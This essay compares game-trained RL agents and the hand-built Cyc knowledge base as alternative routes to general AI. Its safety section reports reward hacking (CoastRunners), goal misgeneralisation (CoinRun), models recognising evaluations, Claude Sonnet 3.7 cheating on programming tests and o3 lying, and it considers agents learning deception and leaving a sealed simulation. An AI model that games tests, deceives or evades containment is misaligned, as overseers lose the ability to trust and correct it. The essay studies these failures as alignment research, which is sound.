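A reinforcement learning agent learns nothing from reward until it receives some. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct clicks, and a random click is right one time in a hundred. An untrained agent would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Self-play avoids this problem in Go because one of two random players still wins, but booking a flight has no opponent to beat, so the agent gets no reward until it completes a booking.

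Andrej Karpathy ran into this problem while working on a Universe agent that operated web pages. In 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the project had been far too early, and that the field's years of RL on games were "a bit of a misstep". *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's summary, gives sparse reward as his reason. An agent that clicks at random rarely earns a reward, so it needs some prior understanding of the world before it can learn anything by trial and error. Language models later supplied that understanding.

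Even when reward arrives, it may carry very little information. OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions in a typical match. If the two sides were equally strong, the result would carry one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, and the learning algorithm would have to use that bit to judge all 20,000 actions. When a language model predicts 20,000 words of text, its training penalty, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, measures the information in each word in bits. If the model typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight, each word carries 3 bits and the whole text carries 60,000.

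| | Dota 2 match, win or lose only | Text of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Actions or predictions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Information in the signal | 1 bit | 60,000 bits |
| Information per step | 0.00005 bits | 3 bits |

Developers can partly make up for this by having agents play more games. At the speed Berner and colleagues report, OpenAI Five played hundreds of millions of matches in its 180 days of actual training, which would take tens of thousands of years to play one after another. Yet the complete list of wins and losses would fit into less than 100 megabytes.

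The calculation exaggerates the difference in two ways. Much of the information in text is trivial, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. Agents can also learn from more than the final result. OpenAI Five received rewards for events such as collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues found important for successful training. Silver and colleagues add that an agent can learn by predicting its future rewards and observations, which gives it something to learn from at almost every step.

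Their answer deals with much of the shortage of information, but the information is still about the game. An agent that predicts every frame of Dota 2 learns a great deal about Dota 2, whereas a model that predicts text learns about medicine, contracts and family quarrels, because people have written about them. For an agent meant to do human jobs, this seems a more serious obstacle than sparse reward.

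Baker and colleagues tested whether their hide-and-seek agents' skills would carry over by retraining the agents on tasks involving memory, navigation and building. On several tasks these agents learned faster or did better than agents without the earlier training, but the differences were "not drastic". The results from XLand were more encouraging. About half an hour of further training often produced large gains on tasks where an agent starting from scratch learned nothing. But those tasks were also in XLand, so the result shows that skills transferred between games, not whether they would transfer to the human world.

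Researchers could have built richer worlds, but it would have been expensive. OpenAI was able to use Dota 2, an existing game with hundreds of thousands of lines of code and more than a decade of development behind it, but nobody had written a comparable simulation of a hospital or a law firm. XLand produced its vast number of tasks by recombining a few ingredients, and the Adaptive Agents Team found that too simple a world could limit the benefit of larger networks. Berner and colleagues suggested that their method could solve any zero-sum contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of it could run at once, but few human jobs fit that description.

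A game-trained agent might well have become a highly capable specialist, or a quick learner of simulated physical tasks, before language models matured. To work in most human professions, it would also have needed experience of people, documents and conversation. Existing text is the most readily available large source of that experience. An agent that learned mainly by predicting this text would get most of its knowledge from it, so its designers would have built a language model by a less direct route.

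### Learning from experience again

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough" with two others, revived the programme in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects it with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that methods that use massive computing power to learn, with little built-in knowledge, eventually beat those that depend on human insight. The lesson doesn't clearly favour games over text, since language models also replaced hand-built knowledge with learning on a massive scale. But Silver objects to human data as well as human design. In a talk in Heidelberg, which Physics World reported, he argued that giving a machine the knowledge people already have doesn't explain how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

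Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports that Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a plan to scale up RL with no pre-training and no human data, in the hope that the system will rediscover language and science and then go beyond them. Sequoia is an investor, so this is a statement of ambition, but the plan is close to a purer form of the original programme.

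*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning (RL) will scale cheaply. Giving OpenAI's reasoning models 100 times as much computing power to think with typically raised their score on a test from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more RL training took about 10,000 times as much computing power, the square of that increase. Earlier estimates suggested that one GPT generation's worth of progress, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, was equivalent to about 1,000 times more thinking. By the same rule, RL would need a millionfold increase to match it. Developers had made large early gains at low cost because RL started as roughly 1% of the cost of training, but Ord thought that these gains were nearly over.

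Ord's evidence comes mostly from a few company charts, one of which had no numbers on its computing axis, and it concerns language models that write out their reasoning. It can't show how an agent would improve if it learned from scratch in a rich simulated world. But it suggests that adding RL to language models worked so well at first because the most compute-intensive part of the learning had already happened. A game-trained agent would have had no such head start. Ord also acknowledges RL's record of taking systems past human level.

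Language models have meanwhile become good at a kind of game that researchers in the old programme might have chosen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games in which players must work out the rules as they go. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, the top score among leading models was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

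A system that learned from text first can later learn to explore an unfamiliar game, which was the ability that Universe and XLand were meant to produce. Astra's training also included RL, though, and outsiders can't say how much of its skill came from that. Its success also doesn't show whether the reverse order would have worked. One reason for doubt is that text teaches a model about the keys, doors and scores it will meet in a new game, while games don't teach an agent what a promise is, which it would need to know to understand a contract. But nobody seems to have tried the reverse order on the same scale. OpenAI Five was trained on only one game, using less than a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁵ operations that Ord gives for pre-training a modern language model.

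## How safe would an intelligence raised in simulated environments have been?

Suppose the programme had worked anyway, and around 2020 a laboratory had built worlds far richer than XLand, where RL agents learned to plan, build, bargain and solve unfamiliar problems about as well as people can. The agents would never have read any text, so they would still have to learn about the human world, and they would already have goals they had picked up in simulation.

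Jan Leike was glad that AI had not developed this way. He had worked at DeepMind before leading research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In a December 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he gave the route AI had taken as his first reason for optimism. In the excerpt reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he argued that agents trained from scratch on games would have been aligned to simple goals such as surviving and winning, and would have known little about human values.

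He returned to the comparison in two interviews the following year. In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he put the chance that some version of OpenAI's plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. The first reason he gave was the success of language models, which already contain a lot of knowledge about what people care about and which anyone can talk to. He told 80,000 Hours that agents trained in Universe might have become very smart without a deep understanding of language or morality.

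Rob Wiblin, interviewing Leike for 80,000 Hours, objected that a model could understand perfectly what people want and still not share the goal. Leike agreed that getting a model to care was the main problem. On AXRP he compared such a model to a very competent sociopath who knows what people want and decides not to do it. His argument is therefore that language models have an advantage in understanding what people want, not that they are more likely to act on it. He also assumed that a game-trained agent would pursue its score, although experiments had already shown that this was not always true.

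### When the score and the purpose differ

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for completing the course. OpenAI used it in an internal test of RL agents, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after being knocked over, and it drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

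This is reward misspecification. The agent did what was rewarded, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. DeepMind (2020) traces the error to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way because the final result comes too rarely to learn from. Shaping is safe if the agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) measures how far along the course the boat is in state s. Apart from the small effect of the discount factor γ, the boat then loses by going back whatever it gained by going forward, so it gets no net shaping reward for a lap of the lagoon. But the designers have to supply Φ, and progress is much harder to define in running a hospital than in a boat race.

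Misspecified rewards are hardly a problem in chess and Go, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Game training succeeded most where the reward was easiest to get right, so those successes are little evidence of how it would have gone elsewhere.

Researchers knew this at the time. OpenAI suggested showing agents how people play, or having people rate the agents' attempts. It also considered letting an agent infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that had seen many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road never matters much. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that the agent learn its reward function from users, because users understand their own aims only implicitly. Leike recalled on AXRP that in an earlier version, agents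 trained on human preferences did almost as well in many Atari games as agents trained on the real score.

A world led by game-trained agents would therefore have had a good alignment method, the one that language models inherited. But the agents would have had to learn far more from it. When a person says which of two attempts is better, the answer carries at most one bit of information about what people want, so a hundred thousand answers carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, roughly the size of a five-page document. That may be plenty for a language model, since the answers only have to pick out one kind of conduct among many that the model can already describe. Leike was surprised at how little data and computing power InstructGPT needed before human raters preferred it to an untuned model 100 times its size. A game-trained agent would have had to use the same small amount of information to learn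 what kindness, consent and property are.

### Two goals with the same score

Even a perfect reward does not determine what an agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

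*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the coins the trained agent collected happened to be in its way, and the small difference could reflect its skill at staying alive rather than an attempt to find the coin.

To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, but neither had learned the goal that was rewarded.

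A small calculation shows why training allowed this. Suppose two players are equally skilful, but one pursues the coin and the other just runs right, bumping into the coin half the time when it is somewhere else. If the coin is somewhere else in a fraction p of levels, the first player averages 10 points and the second averages 10(1 − p) + 5p, or 10 − 5p.

| Levels with the coin away from the right-hand end | "Get the coin" | "Run right" |
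|---|---|---|
| None, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.9 |
| All, after training | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, training cannot favour either goal, however long it runs, so the agent learns whichever is easier. In the second row, the difference is only a tenth of a point, but it always favours the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough. A maze required more variation. An agent that had learned to find cheese near one corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

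The remedy is easy if designers know which coincidence to break. In a rich simulation there would be too many to list, and some would come from things the simulation left out. For example, an agent that learned to fetch objects in a world without people would earn the same reward whether its goal was to fetch the object or to fetch it without hurting anyone. The first goal is simpler, and more episodes would not separate the two. The designers could add simulated bystanders and a penalty for hurting them, but the agent would then learn to avoid only the injuries they had thought to define.

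Varied training also makes this kind of failure more serious. An agent trained in a narrow world tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail when conditions change, while varied worlds like XLand produce skills that still work. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. XLand varied its goals as well as its landscapes, which would have removed many coincidences like the one in CoinRun, but its worlds still had no people in them.

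Detecting a wrong goal automatically would help. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that earns low reward but is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed routine. In a tiny grid world, they could calculate how likely an agent's behaviour was under each explanation. When an agent walked to the square where its target used to be, its path was several million times more likely if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a fixed routine. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

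### What researchers found inside AlphaZero

Developers might instead have looked for goals and beliefs inside the network. AlphaZero is a good test of how well this would have worked, because it played chess at a superhuman level without having seen a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated whether it had still arrived at human ideas about chess.

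For every position, each of the network's 20 blocks produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. McGrath and colleagues tried to recover human concepts from them with probes, which are formulas of the form w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, then tested each probe on new positions. The concepts included 116 of their own, such as forks and pins, and the quantities that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to score a position. As a control, they fitted the same formula to the board position itself instead of the activations. If a probe does better with the activations, the network has computed something close to the concept.

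Many concepts passed this test. The team could also use human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Early in training that estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and only later on subtler matters such as king safety. A second training run followed almost the same course. AlphaZero had apparently found these ideas because they are useful to any chess player. Leike told 80,000 Hours that, in general, nothing guarantees a network will use human concepts, but networks probably learn many of them because they work.

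This is the best evidence that a game-trained intelligence would not have been wholly alien. But a probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues add that the matches tended to be incomplete, and that a correlation doesn't show that AlphaZero used a concept to choose a move. The study also left out the search through future moves that AlphaZero combines with its network. And usefulness explains only why an agent would learn concepts that help it win. An agent raised in simulation would probably have had something like our concept of a ramp or an ambush, but no reason to form a concept of informed consent.

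*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess ideas that AlphaZero used but people lacked. The researchers kept an idea only if they could teach it to another AI and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then turned each idea into puzzles, so that nobody had to put it into words, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them to test whether people could grasp and apply the ideas. The method covered only ideas that a simple formula could pick out, and it explained each plan using one idea at a time.

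People can therefore learn from a network that was trained without human examples. But it took four of the best players alive, in a game whose rules fit on a page. The overseers of a general agent would have been novices at most of what it could do, and they would not have had the kind of written reasoning language models produce to help them.

An agent's skill also doesn't show where it is weak. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned largely through self-play. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting it to make serious blunders, even though they didn't play Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the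 attack still had the underlying weakness.

Self-play probably explains why nobody had noticed the weakness. An agent that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side steers the game towards positions that would expose them. A general agent with this kind of weakness could behave sensibly for years until it met an unusual situation, either by chance or because someone had worked out how to create one.

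### Teammates and rivals

Many of the worlds in this scenario would have contained other agents, and training alongside them might have taught an agent to cooperate. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained agents on a team game set in Quake III Arena, in which the team that captures the other's flag more times in five minutes wins. They changed the map from match to match so that the agents could not memorise it. The agents reached human-level play and cooperated successfully with both people and other agents.

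The agents cooperated with teammates and fought everyone else because both raised the score they shared with their team. Players whose rewards always rise and fall together gain nothing by misleading each other. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any message that helps the listener hurts the speaker, so training favours silence or deception. A programme built on competitive self-play would have given its agents a lot of practice at zero-sum games.

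Most human dealings lie between these extremes, and simulated ones could too. Suppose two agents trade repeatedly. Honest trade earns each of them 3 points a round. Cheating earns 5 points once, but the partner then stops trusting the cheat, who earns only 1 point in each later round. If future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per round, honesty is worth 3/(1 − γ) and cheating is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so honesty earns at least as much as cheating when γ is at least 0.5. Since designers usually set γ just below 1, agents in such a world could well learn to trade honestly.

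They might also have learned something narrower, as the CoinRun agent did. An agent that is honest only with partners who can catch and punish it earns the same score as one that is always honest, as long as all its partners can. The difference would matter when the agent dealt with people, who might be unable to catch or punish an agent far more capable than they are.

The ambiguity could also have helped us. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans care more about food and love. Agents selected for winning in teams might likewise have come to value their teammates for their own sake. Nobody knows how likely that is, or whether such agents would have treated people as teammates.

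### The case for a sealed simulation

The main argument for this route is that an agent that knows only a simulation should be easy to keep in one. It doesn't know it has makers, so it can't plan to deceive them, and it has never heard of tests, so it can't behave differently during one. Language models have read about both. In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, acknowledges early signs that models recognised evaluations. Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused much of this in Claude Opus 4.5, and Leike thinks the effect on its results was fairly small. Developers would hardly have had to worry about an agent recognising evaluations if it had only ever known games.

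But an agent that knows nothing of the outside world can still affect it. A graduate student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program evolved to make moves so far away that its opponents crashed, and it won by default without having any concept of a computer. The hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes had also exploited their simulator without knowing it.

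Simulations are also good for testing. OpenAI hoped in 2016 that Universe would help it find and fix new kinds of failure quickly. Developers can run an agent through millions of episodes, replay one moment with a single detail changed, or train an opponent to look for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did. If n independent tests produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or about three in a million after a million tests.

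Finally, the agent has almost no means of doing harm. It can only press buttons in a game. It has no money or contacts, and it can't speak, so it couldn't persuade an engineer to let it out.

### Putting the agent to work

These protections would have weakened together when the agent started a real job. To be useful in an office or a laboratory, it would have needed to know about people, companies and computers, including the one it ran on. It could then have begun to work out that it had makers who were testing it. It would also have needed accounts, tools and the ability to talk to people.

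The tests would also lose much of their value. The 3/n bound holds only if future situations are drawn from the same source as the tests, and real work comes from a different one. A developer who tested the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end would have found nothing wrong with its goal, but the agent missed the coin about four times in ten once it was moved.

Some developers might have avoided the problem by keeping the agent inside the simulation. They could have given it engineering problems there and used its solutions in the real world, much as chess players learn from AlphaZero, which only plays games. This would have been a fairly safe way to design a better bridge or turbine. It would not have produced an agent that could work as a lawyer or a manager, and a laboratory that kept its agent sealed would have had to compete with laboratories that let theirs out.

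Others might have relied on the agent to obey instructions. Leike's picture of agents devoted to winning fits AlphaZero better than it fits XLand, whose agents received a description of a new goal in each game and learned to pursue it. Such an agent could in principle take orders. But XLand's descriptions covered where coloured shapes should be, and the reward depended on nothing else. An agent trained this way and told to take medicine to a patient's bedside would have had no reason to avoid knocking things over on the way.

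Its developers would therefore have had to teach it human values late, when it was already capable. Language models learn in the opposite order, and recent experience with them suggests that the order matters. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved worryingly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. By late 2025, newer models from several companies behaved much better in Anthropic's automated audits. Leike credits simple measures, such as training on more examples of good conduct. He acknowledges that the audits are an imperfect measure, and the models were not yet superhuman. But the measures worked on models that already understood a description of good behaviour.

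A game-trained agent would have been under the same pressure from RL for its whole existence, and it could not have benefited from such examples until it learned to read. Reading would have given it an understanding of human values without necessarily changing its goals, like Leike's competent sociopath. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes the same comparison for future agents that learn mainly from experience, and predicts that the plan for steering them put forward by proponents of this approach would produce callous agents. Further training might still have replaced the old goals with better ones, but nobody has tested that on a highly capable agent that learned to win before it learned about people.

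## Could Cyc and other hand-built knowledge bases have reached general intelligence?

A game-trained agent would have learned to act first and learned about the human world later, if at all. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wanted to start with knowledge of the human world. His team would write down the common sense that every adult takes for granted, and he expected that a machine with enough of it would learn the rest for itself. He began Cyc in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. Because he pursued this one plan for decades, Cyc is the best available test of whether the symbolic route could have led to general intelligence.

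### Programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat had started from the idea that a program could discover a great deal from a small stock of knowledge. He wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, for his 1976 doctoral thesis. The program began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try. Under one heuristic, AM looked for a looser version of any concept that had very few examples. It scored each possible task by the reasons for doing it and always chose the highest-scoring one. AM reportedly arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat supplied the names when he recognised what the program had found. AM then returned to elementary arithmetic and stopped when no remaining task scored well.

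Lenat's explanation was roughly that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries was about equal to the number of heuristics. AM had a few hundred heuristics and could not invent more, so it made a few hundred discoveries.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent heuristics. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small missiles. But Lenat credited himself with 60% of the victory, because every morning he deleted bad heuristics and added better ones. One rule that EURISKO had invented listed itself as a co-discoverer of whatever other rules found. Eventually the heuristics for finding heuristics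 also stopped producing anything new.

Other researchers could not check this account. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat had described AM too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and Lenat conceded that he should have provided the code. We therefore have only his word for the ratio of heuristics to discoveries. It is less doubtful that both programs needed his help to keep going, since he admitted this himself.

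Lenat concluded that people avoid this kind of exhaustion because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows something about armies can think of encircling an infection with antibiotics. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was held back by the same lack of common sense. A favourite example of his was a medical expert system that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about the reddish spots. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes the principle from his 1989 book: "The more you know, the more and faster you can learn."

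This suggests a threshold below which people have to enter knowledge by hand. Above it, the machine has enough knowledge to learn by reading, and each new fact makes the next one easier to learn. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who built expert systems, set out the theory in "On the thresholds of knowledge" (1991). They held that competence comes mainly from knowledge, that a system in difficulty must be able to fall back on more general knowledge, and that intelligence doesn't require a sophisticated control mechanism that is yet to be discovered. They expected a finished system to need about a million concepts. In one estimate, the computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each to get 900,000.

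### How Cyc works

Cyc's builders wrote down the everyday knowledge that reference books leave out. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't make two tables. To find such rules, the team examined ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had assumed. A reader who sees that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet" knows the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. The team then generalized the rule as far as it would hold, in this case to "animals have heads", before writing it in CycL, Cyc's formal language.

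Nearly all these rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except during surgery. Lenat's team at first gave each rule a numerical certainty, but the numbers were guesses, and they became unmanageable when dozens of people were supplying them. Cyc now collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

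Cyc keeps rules that seem to conflict in separate contexts, each with its own assumptions. "You can see people's noses" belongs in a context that assumes adequate light, and "you cannot see anything" in one that assumes total darkness. A context can also describe a work of fiction or one person's beliefs. To use a rule from another context, Cyc has to bring along any assumptions the two contexts don't share.

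In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) work through a simple inference that uses six rules to determine whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

| Rule | What follows |
|---|---|
| A daughter is a child of her parent | child(d, p) |
| People love their children | loves(p, d) |
| A first step is a significant accomplishment | accomplishment(d, e) |
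| If you see an event, you know who did what | knows(p, d did e) |
| You are happy to learn that someone you love has accomplished something significant | happy(p) |
| People smile when something makes them happy | smiling(p) |

Lenat and Marcus set this up as a proof by contradiction. They add the statement that p is not smiling, derive consequences until two of them conflict, and reject the added statement. The steps also serve as an explanation, because each one is listed with the rule behind it.

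The logic is sound, but the conclusion is only likely, since parents don't always smile. The uncertainty grows as arguments get longer. If each of the six rules held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 94% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step depended on such a rule, all hundred rules would hold only about 37% of the time. Many steps are certain, such as the one from daughter to child, and counterarguments may catch some errors. But a long chain of sensible rules can still lead to an absurd conclusion.

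Speed was a greater difficulty. In his memoir *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggests that Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences. With millions of rules, the number of possible next steps is enormous. To deal with this, the team wrote specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One stores chains of location in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through dozens of steps. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

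Cyc also had a general theorem prover, meant as a last resort. Lenat's team switched it off around 2013, after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Cyc lost nothing and sometimes ran a little faster. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they took, and often wrote another reasoner based on their answers. The theory had predicted that Cyc would get better at learning as it gained knowledge, but in these cases the programmers learned the shortcuts and added them by hand.

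### The forecasts and the record

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent 100 person-years writing about a million axioms, the basic statements from which Cyc reasons. Lenat thought the system was approaching the point where it could begin to learn from text, and had very high hopes for the next ten years. In the essay *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that the result was generally intelligent.

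| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | By 1990 the team had turned to the unwritten knowledge behind the articles |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which reading would be easier than entry by hand | About a million axioms in 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |

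The 1991 forecast is the most useful because it gave a size for the threshold as well as a date. Missing the date would prove little, since large projects are often late. But Cyc eventually passed 10 million assertions and kept growing at much the same pace, doubling about every six years. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported on Cyc's commercial launch. Lenat spoke then of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every axiom by hand before it went in.

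### What outsiders could test

Project Halo compared Cyc with rival systems on questions that none of their builders had seen. Vulcan, a company backed by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began the pilot in 2002. It gave three teams four months to put 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook into formal logic. The teams came from Cycorp (Lenat's company), SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise, and they had 50 sample questions to practise on. Their systems then had to answer new questions from the same syllabus and explain the answers in English. According to Angele, who worked on Ontoprise's system, experts marked the results under the directives of the Educational Testing Service, an American examinations body.

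All three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate. Vulcan had privately set a high standard to expose weaknesses, so this was a success for the symbolic approach, though less clearly one for Cyc. Cycorp drew on thousands of concepts from its existing knowledge base, whereas Ontoprise started from scratch and needed only 345 axioms to answer questions and 138 rules to explain the answers. Cyc explained every answer it got right, and the graders rarely found errors in its explanations, but they marked it down because trivial arithmetic steps obscured the chemistry.

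Halo was a poor test of common sense, however. Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly because the chapters were fairly self-contained and required no reasoning about diagrams or uncertainty. The common-sense rules Cyc had accumulated over two decades could hardly have helped. The pilot does show that a skilled team can write down a technical subject well enough for a machine to pass an exam in it. In 2003 Allen paid Cycorp about $700,000 for work on the wider project. If all of that went on the pilot, it cost around $10,000 per page.

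The Cleveland Clinic gave Cyc a more practical trial, using it to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review describes doctors typing requests, such as one for patients with an infection after a particular heart procedure. Lenat later said that the work required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the system. This is the best evidence that the general knowledge was useful, though it comes from Cyc's own builder. It would be stronger if someone had also tried an ordinary database with a few hundred custom rules on the same job. Some former employees, commenting anonymously online, suspected that such a system would have done most of what customers needed.

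There is little evidence beyond these cases. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Liu also searched for Cycorp's examples of Cyc turning English into logic and found four. One was "A girl is on a white lounge chair", which came from the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's report on a 1994 visit. If Cyc had been close to reading on its own, Cycorp should have had harder examples to show.

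### Four explanations for the failure

Lenat's explanation was that Cyc did not yet know enough. Robin Hanson had doubted in IEEE Spectrum that a store of knowledge like Cyc would soon teach itself, but he defended the project in a 2008 blog debate. He agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and he thought researchers were too willing to start each project from nothing. This was a fair criticism of the field, and language models later confirmed that a broad base of knowledge makes new tasks easier. But Lenat's explanation is hard to refute when applied to Cyc, because a supporter can answer every failure by raising the number of facts required. Lenat did this when he raised the number from 10 million in his 1991 forecast to 100 million in his 2001 forecast.

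Other critics argued that much of what people know cannot be written down as statements. Drew McDermott had been a prominent advocate of putting common sense into logic, but he gave up on the idea in "A critique of pure reason" (1987). He argued that little everyday thought is deduction, and that nobody can usefully write down what people know without also working out how a program would use it. In a reply published with Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1991 paper, Brian Cantwell Smith objected that what a statement means depends on the situation in which someone uses it, and that a database of explicit facts leaves this out. Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Still, the first-step example shows that people can state a lot of common sense explicitly. And Cyc's 1,100 reasoners look like a belated response to McDermott,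 since each one ties some knowledge to a way of using it.

A third difficulty was brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail absurdly just outside the cases its builders had considered. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. The team had entered the rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. Each mistake is easy to correct, but there is no practical way to look for them all. Thirty million assertions make about 450 trillion pairs, and although most pairs never interact, a person has to think of the ones that do. Dividing the assertions into contexts kept contradictions apart but added to the work. In the version of Cyc that Cycorp released to researchers, a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right context for a rule.

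The best-supported explanation is that Cyc never had a working way to learn. In 1994 its builders claimed that it could analyse the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a newspaper. In 2006, when they combined several methods of turning sentences into logic, human reviewers judged about half the results correct. These figures measure different things, so they show neither a decline nor the acceleration that Lenat's theory predicted. If half of what a system learns from reading is wrong, people have to check all of it, so the reading saves them little work.

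Lenat thought that only hand-written knowledge could overcome this obstacle. His 1995 article gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence". A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who feared violence, and Lenat argued that word statistics could not settle such questions. He was right about the statistical methods of 1995, but language models now routinely resolve sentences like this. Their success shows that a machine can acquire common sense from text without a hand-written knowledge base, although Cyc's rules may still have been useful.

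### Ten or a hundred times the effort

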